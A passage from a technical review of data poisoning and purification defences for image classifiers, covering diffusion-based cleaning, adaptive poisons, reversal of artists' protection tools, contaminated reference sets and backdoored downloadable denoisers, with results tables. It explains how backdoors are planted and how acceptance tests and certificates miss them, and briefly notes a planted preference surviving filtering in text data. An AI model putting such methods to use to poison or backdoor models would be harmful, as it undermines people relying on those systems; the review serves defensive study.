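SEP, by contrast, consists of fine-grained changes, and removing it requires both diffusion and added noise. *ECLIPSE* subtracts the clean originals from the diffusion-cleaned images to show what diffusion left behind. The differences look like faint versions of the pictured objects, and *ECLIPSE* concludes that they resemble real features closely enough for the classifier to learn them as a shortcut.

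The pictures are weak evidence for this, because a denoiser that slightly blurs or redraws edges would leave similar outlines on unpoisoned images. The accuracy figures are more convincing. With the same denoiser, accuracy is 45% for SEP and 87% for TAP, another fine-grained poison, so ordinary denoising errors cannot explain the damage from SEP. The noise added at the end probably helps because it stays in the training images and keeps covering what is left of the pattern, whereas the denoiser removes the noise added at the start.

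How much poison survives also seems to depend on the denoiser's training data. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested AVATAR, a diffusion-only cleaner whose denoiser had trained on all 50,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers trained on its output reached 88.5% accuracy against EM and 89.1% against LSP, compared with 27.5% and 39.9% for the diffusion step in *ECLIPSE*. The experiments differ in other ways, but those differences are not obviously large enough to explain the 61-point gap on EM.

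Which clean images are used may matter more than how many. When *ECLIPSE* increased its clean set from 2,000 images to 4,000, average accuracy with all three steps fell from 83.8% to 80.8%, and accuracy against SEP fell from 82.9% to 65.5%. AVATAR's denoiser, by contrast, had learned from the originals of the images it later cleaned.

### Comparison with single-stage training

Adversarial training is the main single-stage defence against these poisons. In the tests in *ECLIPSE*, it averaged 75.6% across nine poisons, compared with 83.7% for the full cleaning method. But the result for adversarial training depends heavily on who ran it:

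| Poison | Full cleaning in *ECLIPSE* | Adversarial training in *ECLIPSE* | Adversarial training in *BridgePure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 82.8 | 68.3 | 83.9 |
| REM | 82.7 | 60.8 | 85.5 |
| LSP | 84.6 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| TAP | 86.1 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| AR | 87.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

Averaged over these five poisons, the cleaning method leads by nine points in the first comparison and by about one in the second. The teams generated their poisons separately, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Still, much of the reported advantage may come from how *ECLIPSE* set up the competing method. Adversarial training also performs very poorly against some poisons. It left accuracy at 9.6% against OPS, which changes a single pixel in each image, because it prepares the classifier for small changes to many pixels rather than a large change to one.

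Cleaning also lowers accuracy when there is no poison. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 90.4%, compared with 89.6% for adversarial training and 85.2% for JPEG compression.

JPEG compression compares better with the full cleaning method on larger images. On ImageNet photographs, with the same type of classifier, JPEG averaged 60.5% accuracy across three poisons and the full method averaged 60.4%. The trained denoiser therefore added nothing on poisoned data in that test, but it kept accuracy slightly higher on unpoisoned data.

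### Poisons aimed at the purifier

*ECLIPSE* tests its defence against an adaptive attacker who knows the design of the denoising network and the greyscale and noise steps. The attacker looks for alterations that would make poisoned images easy to learn even after these steps. The resulting poison reduced accuracy to 25.9% without a defence, but the full cleaning method restored it to 82.6%. *ECLIPSE* presents this as evidence that the defence is robust.

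The attack was a fairly easy test of the defence. The poison was optimised against a classifier made from the denoising network, without running the process of adding noise and removing it step by step. The attack also applied the greyscale and noise steps before the network, while the defence applies them after diffusion. Other methods countered the poison without much difficulty, as JPEG compression restored accuracy to 81.0% and adversarial training restored it to 82.8%.

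Two years later, Wang, who also led the work on *ECLIPSE*, reported a stronger result with Zhang and colleagues in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026). Their poison, DUNE, combines a fine-grained change to the pixels with a small shift in colour and brightness shared by all the images in a class. A cleaning step that removes one of these changes tends to leave the other. The team also optimises the poison against several trained networks at once, so that it does not depend on the quirks of one.

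They compared DUNE with 12 older poisons under seven defences. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Poison | No defence | *ECLIPSE* | Adversarial training | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 18.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| SEP | 9.4 | 82.6 | 62.5 | 81.1 |
| OPS (one pixel) | 25.3 | 61.5 | 40.3 | 80.9 |
| CUDA (a different blur for each class) | 25.5 | 34.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
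| DUNE | 13.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 28.9 |

The cleaning method restored accuracy to between 82% and 87% for ten of the older poisons, but only to 57.5% for DUNE. This overturns the earlier claim that the method is robust to adaptive attack. But the method still did better against DUNE than any of the other six defences, so the result does not favour single-stage training.

CUDA is the case where adversarial training did better. It applies a slightly different blur to each class, so there is no added pattern for the noise to mask, and a classifier can use the blur to identify an image's class. *ECLIPSE* acknowledges that it handles this kind of poison badly, since diffusion models remove only changes of limited size. DUNE's colour shift also exceeds the usual limit of 8 levels per pixel value. Its designers instead limit the shift with measures of visual similarity, which allow larger changes than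 the limits on most older poisons did.

A defender who knows about the colour shift can recover some of the lost accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues evened out the colour channels of each image before JPEG compression, which raised accuracy against DUNE to 68.0%. That is ten points higher than the diffusion-based method, and it doesn't require training a denoiser. The same combination achieved about 80% against older poisons. Random colour shifts combined with random noise left accuracy below 30%.

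Rewriting the data can also fail to remove poison from text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived filtering and paraphrasing of the training set.

### When the data's owner adds the alteration

Many people who alter images in this way are trying to protect them. Before publishing their paintings, artists can use tools such as Glaze and Mist to make small changes meant to stop image generators trained on the paintings from learning to imitate their style. Here the "attacker" is the owner of the data, and the person who cleans the images is getting around the owner's wishes.

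Wang, Lu and colleagues show that a few leaked originals can be enough to undo this protection. The protection tools are public, so someone who has unprotected pictures by the same artist can run them through one to get before-and-after pairs. A model trained on these pairs learns to reverse the alteration, even on protected images whose originals have never leaked.

The model is trained on pairs of clean and protected images, so it learns the alteration itself. Because it also starts from the protected image, it needs little or no extra noise and preserves more detail than ordinary diffusion purification. Ordinary purification uses a denoiser trained only on clean images, so it must add enough noise to hide the alteration.

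On CIFAR-10, 500 pairs raised accuracy against EM from 23.8% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% from unprotected images. TAP was harder to reverse. Accuracy reached 86.8% with 500 pairs and 92.9% with 4,000. On face photographs of 100 people, 500 pairs raised accuracy against EM from 1.7% to 87.8%, the same as for unprotected photographs. Wang, Lu and colleagues report the best of several settings for each case, so these figures show what a well-tuned attempt could achieve.

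The test on the art tools used five or ten leaked paintings to clean 20 protected ones by the same artist, who had given consent. An image generator trained on the cleaned paintings no longer produced the irregular patterns that the protection had caused. The evidence is a set of sample images from one artist, so it is less firm than the accuracy figures.

These results are weak evidence of how well a builder could clean data after a secret attack. A protection tool has to be available to its users, and anyone with access can use it to produce pairs. A secret attacker gives the victim no such tool, so the victim has only an ordinary denoiser and whatever clean images are at hand. The 500 pairs were also far more useful than clean images alone, restoring more accuracy than mixing 4,000 unprotected images into the protected training set.

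Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services check whether users own the images they submit, which would make pairs harder to obtain. Another approach is to make the alteration harder to remove. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) alters an image's compressed representation instead of its pixels, and reports that the changes survive diffusion purification when someone trains an image generator on the purified images. That test used an ordinary purifier that was not trained on pairs.

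## Denoisers and filters that learn from contaminated data

In most of the experiments so far, the denoiser learned from clean images that the attacker could not reach. A builder with only one dataset, like the hospital with its archive of scans, has to train the denoiser on the same images it will clean, including any poison. A filter that compares images with a reference set has a similar problem if that set contains unnoticed poison.

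Published results suggest that purifiers tolerate contamination well and that filters with a reference set do not. The evidence for purifiers is weaker than it looks because the favorable tests used poisons aimed at the classifier, not the purifier.

### Two purifiers that rely on the clean majority

Bhat and colleagues tested a diffusion model and an energy-based model. An energy-based model is a network that gives every image a number, its energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. During training, developers lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of images that the model generates, until the two balance. To clean an image, the model repeatedly moves it towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

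new image = image − s × (slope of the energy at that image) + √(2s) × noise

Here s is the step size. Poisoned images tend to start with unusually high energy, and the steps move them towards more natural-looking images. Unlimited steps would remove the original picture along with the poison. Bhat and colleagues use 150 steps for most tests, few enough that a picture of a horse is still recognizable as one.

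Branch and colleagues instead pass each image through a narrow bottleneck. An encoder reduces a CIFAR-10 image to an 8-by-8 grid of number lists, and the model replaces each list with the nearest of 512 stored in a codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the bottleneck carries 64 × 9 = 576 bits per image, compared with 24,576 in the original. Branch and colleagues argue that this is enough to encode the picture but too little to also encode the poison. They also train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp, realistic images.

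Both purifiers learn from all the images, so if 1% of them are poisoned, those images contribute only about 1% of the training signal.

### Purifiers trained on poisoned images

Bhat and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 purifiers on photographs from a separate dataset, ImageNet. In another test, they contaminated the purifiers' training data with Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that adds a faint pattern to images of the attacker's chosen class. They used patterns for all ten classes at once but do not say what share of the images carried them.

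They then used the purifiers to clean data for classifiers under Narcissus attack. Each cell gives the average attack success rate with clean accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

| Purifier | Poison in its training data | Attack with 8-level pattern | Attack with 16-level pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | None | 2.6 (91.5) | 4.6 (90.3) |
| Diffusion | 8-level | 1.7 (89.0) | 4.8 (85.2) |
| Diffusion | 16-level | 1.6 (88.0) | 2.9 (83.7) |
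| Energy-based | None | 1.6 (91.4) | 8.7 (88.2) |
| Energy-based | 8-level | 1.6 (91.1) | 5.4 (87.6) |
| Energy-based | 16-level | 1.3 (90.8) | 17.7 (85.6) |

Attack success rose noticeably in only one case, when the energy-based model was trained on 16-level patterns and then used to remove them. The average success rate doubled, and the rate for the worst class rose from 23% to 44%. Because results vary widely between classes, the difference in averages is a little under twice its standard error and could still be due to chance.

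The diffusion model still protected against the attack, but accuracy fell by as much as 6.6 points. Bhat and colleagues describe both purifiers as highly robust to contamination, which is fair for attack success but overlooks this loss. Contamination may have made the diffusion model distort images more, which would remove both poison and useful detail.

Branch and colleagues trained their purifier on the same CIFAR-10 set that it later cleaned, with 1% of the images poisoned:

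| Attack | Success without defence | Success after cleaning | Clean accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 44% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 46% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Narcissus | 44% | 1.64% | 94.6% |

Branch and colleagues did not train a second purifier on clean data, so their results do not show whether contamination did harm. They say their training protocol matches that of Bhat and colleagues, but the main purifiers in that work learned from separate images. Branch and colleagues also clean test images before classification, so their purifier can remove the Narcissus trigger at test time. The 1.64% therefore does not show whether the classifier itself learned the backdoor.

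Branch and colleagues report that the purifier rebuilds images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which means a typical error of less than 2.6 brightness levels. That precision is also surprising for 576 bits. A network with 300 million parameters might achieve it partly by memorising its 50,000 training images, and it could then memorise poison as well. The low attack success suggests that it did not preserve these particular poisons, but a pattern that is easier to memorise might survive.

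### When the denoiser learns the trigger

A much simpler trigger did survive in a test in *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023). The method puts each training image through five rounds of adding and removing noise. A classifier trained on the uncleaned data labels ten of the images produced in each round. If the label changes, the original image probably contained a trigger, and the method replaces it with a cleaned version and a corrected label.

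The test used five backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. One was BadNets, whose trigger is a small visible patch such as a white square. The table compares denoisers trained on different data, and its last two columns are averages:

| Denoiser's training data | BadNets success | Success of the other four | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
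| ImageNet photographs | 0.8% | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| Photographs of faces | 1.4% | 0.8% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 containing BadNets poison | 99.8% | 1.0% | 92.9% |

The contaminated denoiser gave no protection against BadNets, the trigger it had learned, but it still removed the other four triggers. It also didn't spread BadNets to the other datasets, and the trigger worked less than 1% of the time on classifiers trained on them. The method relabelled 85% of the BadNets poisons, but the remaining 15%, about 700 images, were enough to plant the backdoor.

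This pattern fits the formula Scarvelis and Solomon derived for contaminated diffusion models. Under this formula, a small amount of poison mainly changes how the denoiser treats images that resemble it. A builder who tested this denoiser on clean images, or on triggers absent from its training data, would probably find nothing wrong.

A clean majority does not prevent this kind of learning. Suppose one training image in 1,000 carries a fixed 8-level pattern covering the whole picture. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the pattern has an L2 size of up to 3.48. Under noise with σ = 0.5, it still stands out by about seven standard deviations over the whole image. If the pattern never occurs naturally and the denoiser can otherwise tell what the picture should look like, typical odds that a noisy image from the poisoned group carries the pattern are

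(1/999) × exp(3.48² / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 30 million to 1

A denoiser that had learned this dataset perfectly would therefore restore the pattern, even though 99.9% of its training images were clean. The tolerance that Bhat and colleagues found must depend partly on real networks failing to learn faint patterns or failing to recognise them under noise.

A solid patch in a fixed place is probably much easier for a network to learn. Size alone does not explain the difference, because a 3-by-3 white square on a mid-grey background has an L2 norm of about 5.2, between those of the largest possible 8-level pattern (3.5) and the largest 16-level one (7.0).

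### Poisons aimed at the denoiser's training

None of these tests used poison optimised to corrupt the purifier. To make a Narcissus pattern, the attacker trains a substitute classifier and looks for changes that strongly suggest the chosen class. Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope also target the classifier. BadNets uses a plain patch that isn't optimised against anything, which makes its success against the contaminated denoiser more worrying.

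An attacker who targeted the denoiser's training would have to solve a problem with one more layer than the one Koh and colleagues posed for filters:

choose the poisons P to maximise the attack's success on θ

where φ comes from training the denoiser on data that include P, and θ comes from training the classifier on images cleaned by φ

Solving this exactly would take a lot of computation, but an attacker may not need to. A trigger that is easy for denoisers to learn and useful for classification might be enough. A denoiser that ignores labels can learn the trigger from images of any class, so some of the planted images could have correct labels and serve only to make the denoiser treat the trigger as normal. Attack A on the small PCA pipeline worked this way, using correctly labelled points to redirect the denoiser. For diffusion models, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who plants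 a backdoor by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning.

Bhat and colleagues think it unlikely that an attacker could reach both the purifier's training data and the classifier's, but doing so is easy when a builder trains both on the same dataset.

A purifier trained on poisoned data can learn to produce new poison. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a purifier that learns to estimate the attacker's alteration to each image. When only part of the dataset was poisoned, the model also estimated alterations for the clean images, and adding these to the clean images made them act as poison. The purifier's designers did this deliberately to detect contamination. The result shows that such a model can transfer what it learned from poisoned images to clean ones, but it does not show that the purified images were harmful.

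### A few poisons in the reference set

Many defences need a small set of images known to be clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens to five of them when poison gets into that set:

| Defence | Task | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Finds 99.95% | Finds 3.1% |
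| MNTD | Recognise models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.9 | Score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| MW-Net | Train despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

MNTD would score 50 by guessing at random. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 97.4% of the time, and false labels reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

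According to the paper's abstract, all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison. The results support this only for I-BAU, where the poison rate was 0.8%. The rate was exactly 1% for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse, and 20% for MW-Net, which still performed much better than no defence. The broader point holds, since four of the five defences lost most of their value with 3% poison or less.

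The damage also varies between runs. When Zeng and colleagues drew the frequency detector's reference images at random from a dataset with 5% poison, the detector found 45% of the BadNets poisons. It found fewer with a single poison in the set, but even 45% is less than deleting half the images at random would be expected to remove.

A contaminated reference set does more harm than contaminated purifier training data, partly because the set is so small. One image is 1% of a 100-image reference set but 0.002% of CIFAR-10's training set. The defence also uses every reference image as a trusted example. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to some of the reference images, and train the model to label those images correctly. If the set includes poisoned images with the attacker's label, they train the model to give that label when the trigger is present. I-BAU adds the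 trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues suggest this is why a few poisoned images can cancel I-BAU's effect.

A purifier, by contrast, models the bulk of the data and doesn't depend on any single image being clean, which protects it from scattered contamination. It is more vulnerable to a repeated trigger, because the images containing the trigger form a small but consistent group that the purifier can learn, as the BadNets test shows.

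### Checking the reference set by hand

The obvious precaution is to have people inspect the reference images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each dataset used a different attack, which poisoned 10% of the images. Three inspectors checked each dataset, viewing every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean and correctly labelled.

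Inspectors missed about 8% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the labels, and about 11% when both the labels and the images had been changed. They missed over 86% when the images had correct labels and subtle alterations. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

With those error rates, inspection would reduce clean-label contamination only from 10% to about 9.5%. For attacks that change both labels and images, it would leave about 1.3%, still in the range that disabled some of the defences. Inspectors might do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels wide, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

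### Sifting out a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues propose selecting the reference set automatically. They assume that poisoned images differ from clean ones in a way that makes them hard to predict for a model trained only on clean images. Their method looks for the split of the dataset that makes this difference largest:

choose the subset B to maximise the total loss of θ on the images outside B

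where θ comes from training on B, and B contains most of the data and the same number of images from each class

Because there are too many possible subsets to try them all, the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from the image's loss. It trains five pairs of classifier and weighting network, gives them randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights each image receives. The highest-weighted images in each class become the reference set.

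On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 selected images contained no poison under any of 12 attacks, and selection took about 500 seconds. Five older selection methods often did worse than choosing at random. On a dataset of traffic signs, the BadNets attack succeeded 97% of the time after the I-BAU defense used a random reference set, compared with 13% with a clean set and 11% with the selected set.

The method succeeds partly because it needs so few images that it can discard even clean ones that look slightly doubtful. A poison must therefore look cleaner than most clean images to be selected. Zeng and colleagues first altered the poisons to lower their loss under a clean model, then to raise their weights under the trained networks, but neither attack got a poison into the top 1,000. They did not optimise the poisons through the whole selection process, which they leave as an open problem.

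When the attacker altered images subtly and left their labels correct, the selected subset stayed clean only up to about 5% of the traffic-sign dataset. That is too few images to train a good classifier, but it might be enough for a denoiser, since *ECLIPSE* trains one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 4% of the set. Neither paper tests this combination, which would not help if the attacker had altered every image.

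### Using known poisons as well

An investigation that confirms some images as clean may also find a few poisons. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both. Their standard reference set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar every other training image is to each of the 22. The filter then calculates

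poison score = (total weight of the verified poisons) / (total weight of all verified images)

where a verified image's weight grows exponentially with its similarity to the image under test. The filter deletes every image that scores at least 0.5. Nothing is fitted to the 22 images, which avoids the overfitting that would otherwise be likely with so few examples.

Against three attacks aimed at single images, the filter found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average. Attack success fell to 5% or less, from as much as 100% without a defence. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean, but the filter deleted no more than 2% of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only half the poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 30% to 10%, or from six of 20 runs to two.

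Backdoors were harder to remove. The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison so that each one has more effect:

| Backdoor | Success without defence | Success after filtering | Clean accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94.7% |

FLARE, the filter developed by Hou and colleagues, reduced the success rates of the three Wicked attacks to 7–10%, but clean accuracy fell to about 50%. The purifiers reduced Narcissus's success rate to below 2%, though the attack was weaker in those tests even without a defense, at 44%.

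Training the extractor takes about 30 minutes, and screening 50,000 images takes another four. The main burden is the expert work of verifying the images, including finding poisons that look normal. The verified clean images also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them without regard to class, the filter wrongly deleted eight to ten times as many clean images.

Classifiers trained from scratch on the data filtered for gradient matching lost about five points of accuracy. The deletions probably do not explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell by a similar amount with another filter that deleted only about 200 images.

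Han and colleagues did not test the effect of poisons in the verified clean set, but their formula can be used to estimate it. With 20 verified clean images and two verified poisons, the filter deletes an image if a verified poison weighs at least ten times as much as a clean image on average. If one of the 20 images is actually a poison that weighs as much as the other two, the required ratio rises to 19. If two are poisons, no ratio is high enough, and the filter misses the attack.

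In these tests, a tenth of the attacked class was poisoned. If the people checking the images were no better than the inspectors in the earlier study, one of that class's two supposedly clean examples would be a poison about 17% of the time, and both would be about 1% of the time. Han and colleagues assume a careful forensic check instead of a quick look, so the risk should be lower.

They did not test adaptive attacks either. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two confirmed examples would reveal little about the rest. This would probably make each poison less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

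### How much separate data helps

Training the denoiser on data from another source avoids much of the risk, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a denoiser trained on ImageNet cleaned CIFAR-10 almost as well as one trained on clean CIFAR-10, with 0.7 points less accuracy. One trained only on faces lost 3.2 points but still stopped all five backdoors. Bhat and colleagues also found that purifiers trained on pictures of flowers or faces still stopped Narcissus. The energy-based model lost little accuracy, while the diffusion model lost more. The certificate from Hong and colleagues also requires separate data.

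The separate data does not have to be completely clean. Zhou and colleagues recommend that builders without a trustworthy source train the denoiser on data from several untrusted sources, because the denoiser failed only against a trigger it had seen in training. But two scraped datasets may contain the same images, and an attacker who publishes poisoned images widely could get the same trigger into both.

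The hospital would do better to train its denoiser on another hospital's scans than on photographs of flowers. All these transfer results come from ordinary photographs, and Han and colleagues warn that their own extractor may work less well on medical images. A denoiser trained on scans from a different kind of machine could also remove details that matter in this archive, so the hospital would need to check the denoised scans for lost lesions as well as for triggers.

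## A downloaded denoiser with a hidden backdoor

Builders who want a denoiser trained on separate data often download one. This avoids contamination from their own dataset, but they then have to trust whoever published the model. *SemPurify* (2026), a recent backdoor defence, openly accepts this trade-off. It cleans images with a downloaded restoration network and does no further training, so that poison in the data cannot influence the network.

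Downloading a denoiser saves the builder weeks of training, and an attacker can save the same time by adding a backdoor to a published model. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) did this in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* by fine-tuning a clean model for a few epochs. The backdoored models generated a fixed picture, such as a cat, when the starting noise contained a trigger. That attack has limited practical use because an attacker rarely controls the noise on someone else's computer. But when a diffusion model cleans submitted images, the attacker can put the trigger on an image they submit.

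Li and colleagues studied this second situation with both an altered denoiser offered for download and a clean one fine-tuned on partly poisoned data. They cite the discovery of over 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, as evidence that the threat from altered downloads is realistic.

### What the altered denoiser does

The trigger is a faint adversarial pattern that covers the whole image and misleads classifiers. A denoiser without the backdoor would remove it, so the attacker trains the denoiser further, on images with and without the trigger, until it keeps the trigger in its output.

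The altered denoiser still cleans ordinary images and removes other adversarial patterns. When an image carries the trigger, the denoiser restores the picture but leaves the trigger in place, so the classifier receives a misleading image. The denoiser that learned the BadNets patch from contaminated data also failed to remove one particular pattern, but here the attacker causes the failure deliberately and chooses a pattern that already misleads classifiers.

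Li and colleagues also tried a denoiser that adds an adversarial pattern to images containing a small, harmless patch. It misled the classifier on 87.3% of images with the patch, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often collapsed. They suggest that preserving a pattern interferes less with normal denoising than turning one image into another.

### How well the attack works

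The main tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that Li and colleagues sorted into eight classes. Untargeted success counts any wrong answer. AutoAttack is a standard set of adversarial attacks, unrelated to the trigger. All figures are in per cent:

| Dataset | Denoiser | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
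|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 11.6 | 10.4 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered | 81.7 | 78.4 | 89.0 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Honest | 41.6 | 0.8 | 61.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered | 94.1 | 77.2 | 60.1 | 50.9 |
| CelebA | Honest | 37.2 | 18.7 | 75.4 | 40.5 |
| CelebA | Altered | 70.5 | 62.1 | 75.3 | 39.7 |

Most of the 11.6% attack success rate with an honest denoiser on CIFAR-10 is ordinary error, because the same system misclassifies 10.8% of unmarked images. The honest denoiser therefore removes nearly all of the trigger's effect. It does less well on CelebA, where the error rate is about 13 percentage points higher on marked images than on unmarked ones.

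Adding more noise before denoising does not stop the attack. Its success rate stayed around 78% as Li and colleagues varied the starting point from step 25 to step 125 of the 1,000-step schedule. The rate was 88.9% with one denoising pass instead of many, the method Hong and colleagues use to clean training sets. Trigger size mattered much more. A trigger covering a quarter of the image succeeded only about 10% of the time, no more than the ordinary error rate.

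### Transfer to other classifiers

The attacker doesn't know the victim's classifier and has to design the trigger using stand-ins. Li and colleagues tested three sets of stand-ins on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives untargeted and then targeted success, in per cent:

| Victim's classifier | One convolutional stand-in | Three convolutional stand-ins | One convolutional stand-in and a vision transformer |
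|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.6 / 67.5 | 81.7 / 78.4 | 81.4 / 67.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.4 / 75.4 | 84.5 / 82.1 | 79.7 / 75.4 |
| DLA-34 | 79.3 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 76.5 | not reported |
| Vision transformer | 35.4 / 10.4 | 38.2 / 12.7 | 57.3 / 36.5 |
| Swin Transformer | not reported | not reported | 54.6 / 38.1 |

The first three victim models are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead splits the image into patches and compares them with one another, and triggers designed on convolutional networks transfer poorly to it. The targeted rate on the transformer is 10.4%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images already belong to the attacker's class, so if the count includes those images, the attack has almost no effect.

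The vision transformer is less easily misled by the trigger, but it does not make the denoiser safe. The denoiser presumably preserves the trigger whichever classifier comes next. Adding a transformer to the stand-in models raised targeted success to 36.5%. On larger ImageNet photographs, a trigger designed on one convolutional network reached 41.6% against a vision transformer.

The headline figure of 81.7% also may not come from the default attack, which the paper describes as using one stand-in. In the table, that version scored 78.6% against the same classifier, and the headline figures match the version with three stand-ins. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

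Denoising networks other than diffusion models are also at risk. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, altered five such networks and tested them with three unaltered ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 1.4 points, while the attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of marked images. Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors, since accuracy on unmarked images was only 63% to 72%. *BadSR* (2025) reports a similar effect from networks that increase an image's resolution.

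### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who cannot replace the denoiser may still be able to plant the backdoor through its fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an honest model on CIFAR-10 after adding the trigger to some of the images:

| Share of images poisoned | Untargeted attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

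The purifiers that Bhat and colleagues trained on Narcissus patterns mostly continued to remove them. The tests differ in several ways. For example, those purifiers cleaned training data, while the denoiser here cleans inputs to a finished classifier. Still, the new result shows that a diffusion model can learn a faint pattern even when 99% of its training images are clean. The model partly learned the pattern here from only three images in 1,000.

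### Why acceptance tests miss the backdoor

A careful user will test a downloaded model before relying on it. Chou and colleagues describe a user who generates images, scores their quality, and accepts the model if the scores match the publisher's claims. Someone choosing a denoiser would also measure accuracy on clean and adversarial images. The altered CIFAR-10 denoiser loses 0.2 points of accuracy on clean images and 2.2 points on adversarial ones. The user has no unaltered copy to compare it with, and the publisher can advertise the lower figures.

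Testing on more images would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary photographs almost never contain the trigger. Standard adversarial tests are also likely to miss it. The tests here changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, but the trigger makes up 5% of a marked image and can change a value by almost 13. These tests also usually calculate a new pattern for each image, while the backdoor responds to one fixed pattern that only the attacker knows.

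### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate can give false reassurance for the same reason. Li and colleagues applied randomized smoothing, the voting method described earlier, to test images. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given radius will alter the answer. These are the results on 500 images from each dataset at radius 0.5:

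| Dataset | Denoiser | Certified accuracy, ordinary images | Certified accuracy, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Honest | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered | 25.6% | 2.4% |

The attack does not break the proof, which holds even for a malicious denoiser. Each guarantee covers only images within 0.5 of the one tested. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the trigger can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to

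0.05 × √3,072 = 2.8

so a marked image can be well outside the guaranteed region. A user who certifies 500 ordinary photographs gets correct statements about the immediate surroundings of those photographs. The mistake is to treat 59.8% as a property of the system that will hold for whatever people submit.

Certifying each image as it arrives might not reveal the attack either, since a certified answer can be wrong. The 8.7% figure counts only correct certified answers, so it does not show how many of the other images received no certificate and how many received a certified wrong answer.

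Li and colleagues also report that, with the altered denoiser, certified accuracy on marked CIFAR-10 images is higher at radius 1.0 (17.4%) than at 0.5. This is impossible for a single system tested on the same images, because any guarantee that holds out to 1.0 also holds out to 0.5. They suggest that larger disturbances disrupt the trigger. That could explain the result if they used more noise for the larger radius, but they give a noise level of 0.5 for the whole experiment.

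### Attempts to stop the attack

Li and colleagues tested three general defences on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success | Cost or remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cleaned image within 8 levels of the input | 85.6% | 33.4% accuracy on adversarial images |
| Keep it within 16 levels | 87.4% | 83.9% accuracy on adversarial images |
| Adversarial training of a ResNet-50 classifier | 22.2% untargeted, 10.0% targeted | About 80% clean accuracy |
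| The same, against an adaptive attacker | 49.5% untargeted, 28.1% targeted | About 82% clean accuracy |
| Pruning the denoiser | Below 20% targeted | Below 25% clean accuracy |

Limiting how much the denoiser can change an image does not stop this attack, because the attack works when the denoiser leaves the trigger in place. The limit mainly prevents the denoiser from removing other adversarial patterns.

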